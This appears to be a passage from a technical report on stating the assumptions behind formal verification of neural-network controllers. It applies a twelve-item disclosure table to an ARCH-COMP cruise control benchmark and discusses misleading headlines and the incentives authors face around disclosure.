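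| Item | What to state | A result that depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | hazard, requirement and exact formula | the summary of ACAS Xu property 6 is false, though the formula holds |
| Network and arithmetic | fingerprint of the file, number format, any later compression | one image classifier scored 98% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1% in 32-bit |
| Plant model | equations and limits on their error | Euler's method produced false crashes on the simulated highway |
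| Initial set and horizon | every range, every variable fixed at one value, duration | one ACAS Xu encounter is safe for 60 seconds and unsafe at 61 |
| Sensing and timing | limits on error, missing readings and delay; control period | reflective walls made verified racing cars crash |
| Other agents | everything the model lets them do | VerticalCAS passes or fails depending on the pilot |
| Type of guarantee | every case, or α, δ and the distribution | SobolBox returned "holds" after sampling |
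| Tool and proof check | version, settings, known limits, independent checks | two tools returned false "holds" answers on SoundnessBench |
| Evidence for each assumption | enforced, measured, judged or none | nobody had tested the racing car's lidar equation on shiny walls |
| Sensitivity | how far each assumption can fail before the result does | a taxiing aircraft passed with limits covering 99.68% of errors and failed at 99.7% |
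| Cases left unknown | share of the initial set without a verdict | 18% of cells in the colour version of emergency braking |
| Not examined | relevant conditions that nobody analysed | a one-second delay can defeat the best VerticalCAS proof |

The four grades of evidence differ in strength. Engineers can enforce a control period and measure sensor errors, but they may have only expert judgement about how other drivers behave. When there is no evidence, writing "none" is better than leaving the entry blank, because a blank may be an oversight.

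The last two items are easy to confuse. A case is unknown if someone ran the tool on it and got no verdict, and unexamined if nobody ran the tool on it. More computing time on the problems already run would not resolve an unexamined case.

### The format applied to cruise control

The cruise control result from the 2026 ARCH-COMP round is a useful test because all four tools produced it and the benchmark is public.

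| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Hazard: collision. Requirement: safe following distance. Formula: distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 × ego speed |
| Network and arithmetic | Public benchmark network, five layers of 20 neurons, analysed as a real-number function. Rounding in a deployed program not covered |
| Plant model | Three equations per car, with lag and air drag. No allowance for error in the equations |
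| Initial set and horizon | Lead car at 90–110, speed 32–32.2. Ego car at 10–11, speed 30–30.2. Both accelerations exactly zero. 5 seconds |
| Sensing and timing | Exact readings, no delay, a new command every 0.1 seconds |
| Other agents | One lead car, which brakes with a constant command of −2 from the start. No other traffic |
| Type of guarantee | Every case in the initial set |
| Tool and proof check | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verify this version. immrax verifies one with continuous control. No separately checked proof |
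| Evidence for each assumption | None. The competition report includes no measurements from a real car |
| Sensitivity | Not reported (estimates below) |
| Cases left unknown | None |
| Not examined | Harder braking, closer starts, sensor error, cars already accelerating, slopes, wet roads, anything after 5 seconds |

The entry for the property matters because Sasaki and colleagues introduce this benchmark as a collision check, but the formula requires a much larger distance than avoiding a collision does. A positive result therefore also rules out a collision within the model. If the tools had found a violation, a headline reporting a crash could have been false.

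The tools' agreement is fairly strong evidence that the verdict is right, because JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach use different software to bound the network and to track the plant's state, and CORA uses different set shapes from either. The result from immrax is weaker evidence because that tool analysed a different timing model.

Nobody has published a sensitivity analysis for this network, but the benchmark's equations allow a rough one if the zero-acceleration controller is used in place of the network. That controller passes with about 15 metres to spare. The estimates below change one condition at a time and ignore air drag.

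| Condition | Proved for the network | Where the stand-in starts to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car's braking command | −2 | about −3.5 |
| Smallest starting distance | 79 metres | about 64 metres |
| Duration | 5 seconds | about 6.7 seconds |

The stand-in stays safe through the sixth second but fails in the seventh. Its limits also affect each other. If the lead car brakes with a command of −3, the smallest safe starting distance rises from 64 to about 74 metres. An ego car that starts out accelerating at 1 metre per second squared uses up about 3 metres of the margin before its acceleration fades.

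The distance rule requires only about 52 metres at the start. A driver at 60 metres could therefore be obeying the rule, but the proof does not cover what happens next. Readers are probably more likely to miss this omission than any of the others, because "a safe start" sounds as though it includes every distance that meets the rule.

The real network may do better or worse than the stand-in. To find out, engineers can increase the lead car's braking in small steps and rerun the verifier until the proof fails. To test sensor error, they can widen the range of distances that the network receives at each step without changing the actual distance between the cars. The stand-in can't be used to test sensor error because it doesn't use sensor readings.

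### Headlines

Most people will read only a title or a press release. An accurate headline need not be much longer than a misleading one.

| Misleading | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Mathematical proof shows that AI cruise control always keeps a safe distance | In a model, AI cruise control copes with five seconds of gentle braking |
| Tests show with 99.9999% confidence that the controller is safe | Tests show with 99.9999% confidence that at most 0.1% of similar runs fail |
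| Spacecraft docking controller fails formal verification | Formal verification of spacecraft docking controller is inconclusive |

The cruise control headline is based on a real proof about a safe distance. It is misleading because "always" removes the time limit and the condition on braking, and because the headline has no reference to a model.

In the second pair, the misleading version expresses confidence that the controller is safe, rather than that its failure rate is within a limit. The accurate version includes the word "similar" because the limit applies only if future runs resemble the tests.

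The docking headline is misleading in the other direction, because readers will take "fails" to mean that the spacecraft did something dangerous. The property is a speed limit that becomes stricter as the spacecraft approaches its target, and no tool found a trajectory that breaks it.

When space is short, authors should keep the conditions that would most change a reader's decision. For cruise control, these are the gentle braking and the five seconds. They can leave out the verifier's name and running time, which matter mainly to other researchers.

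### Are such reports too long?

Li and colleagues suggest that page limits may explain some of the omissions they found, but the completed cruise control entry takes less than a page. Papers that use a public benchmark can cite its definition for most items and state only what they changed. For immrax, that would be one sentence about continuous control.

The sensitivity analysis adds computing time, though often not much. CORA verifies the cruise controller in about 3 seconds, so 20 variations would take about a minute. CROWN-Reach needs almost an hour for the quadrotor, and 20 variations would take about 19 hours. When verification takes that long, authors could test only the assumption they trust least.

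Readers may skip long reports. In a uniform table, an entry about a lidar that cannot detect shiny walls looks no more important than eleven harmless entries. Authors can put the assumption most likely to fail in the abstract and leave the rest in the table. The seL4 developers have kept their published list of assumptions short enough to use.

The amount of detail in a report can also depend on how dangerous a failure would be. SAE International and EUROCAE plan to do this in their standard, where the possible effect of a failure determines which objectives a developer has to meet and what evidence to keep. A benchmark paper might write "none" under evidence. For a car on public roads, the same entry could require months of measurements, but these would be needed to establish the guarantee even if nobody wrote a report.

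### Does disclosure penalise candid authors?

If two teams submit equally good proofs to a conference, and one lists eight conditions it did not examine while the other lists none, a hurried reviewer may well prefer the second paper. The survey does not measure how reviewers react, so the size of this penalty is unknown, but teams plainly have an incentive to leave such conditions out. ARCH-COMP's tables have a similar effect, since they show a tick for CORA's partial proof for CartPole and a question mark for JuliaReach's more extensive proof for docking.

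Voluntary disclosure cannot solve this, because the least candid team gains the most by staying silent. A required form with the same twelve entries for every team can help, because the second team would have to either list the same eight conditions or leave a blank that a reviewer can ask about. Competition organisers could also replace the tick with the share of the initial set that each tool proved, so that a partial proof earns partial credit.

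Another remedy is to state the assumptions in the benchmark problem itself. When a VNN-LIB file uses the type "real", all verifiers have the same explicit permission to ignore rounding, so no team looks worse for admitting that it does. Benchmark designers could do the same for sensors by writing "exact readings" or "errors up to 0.5 metres" into the problem.

Regulators can also make it safer for developers to disclose faults. According to the SAE and EUROCAE slides, a trained model may qualify for use with "Open Problem Reports", which are records of known, unresolved faults. Developers have less reason to hide problems if they can list them and still win approval.

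A team can still fill the form with vague entries. Li and colleagues require an assumption to be something that could be false, which helps because it excludes "sensors are accurate" but allows "the distance reading is never wrong by more than 0.5 metres".
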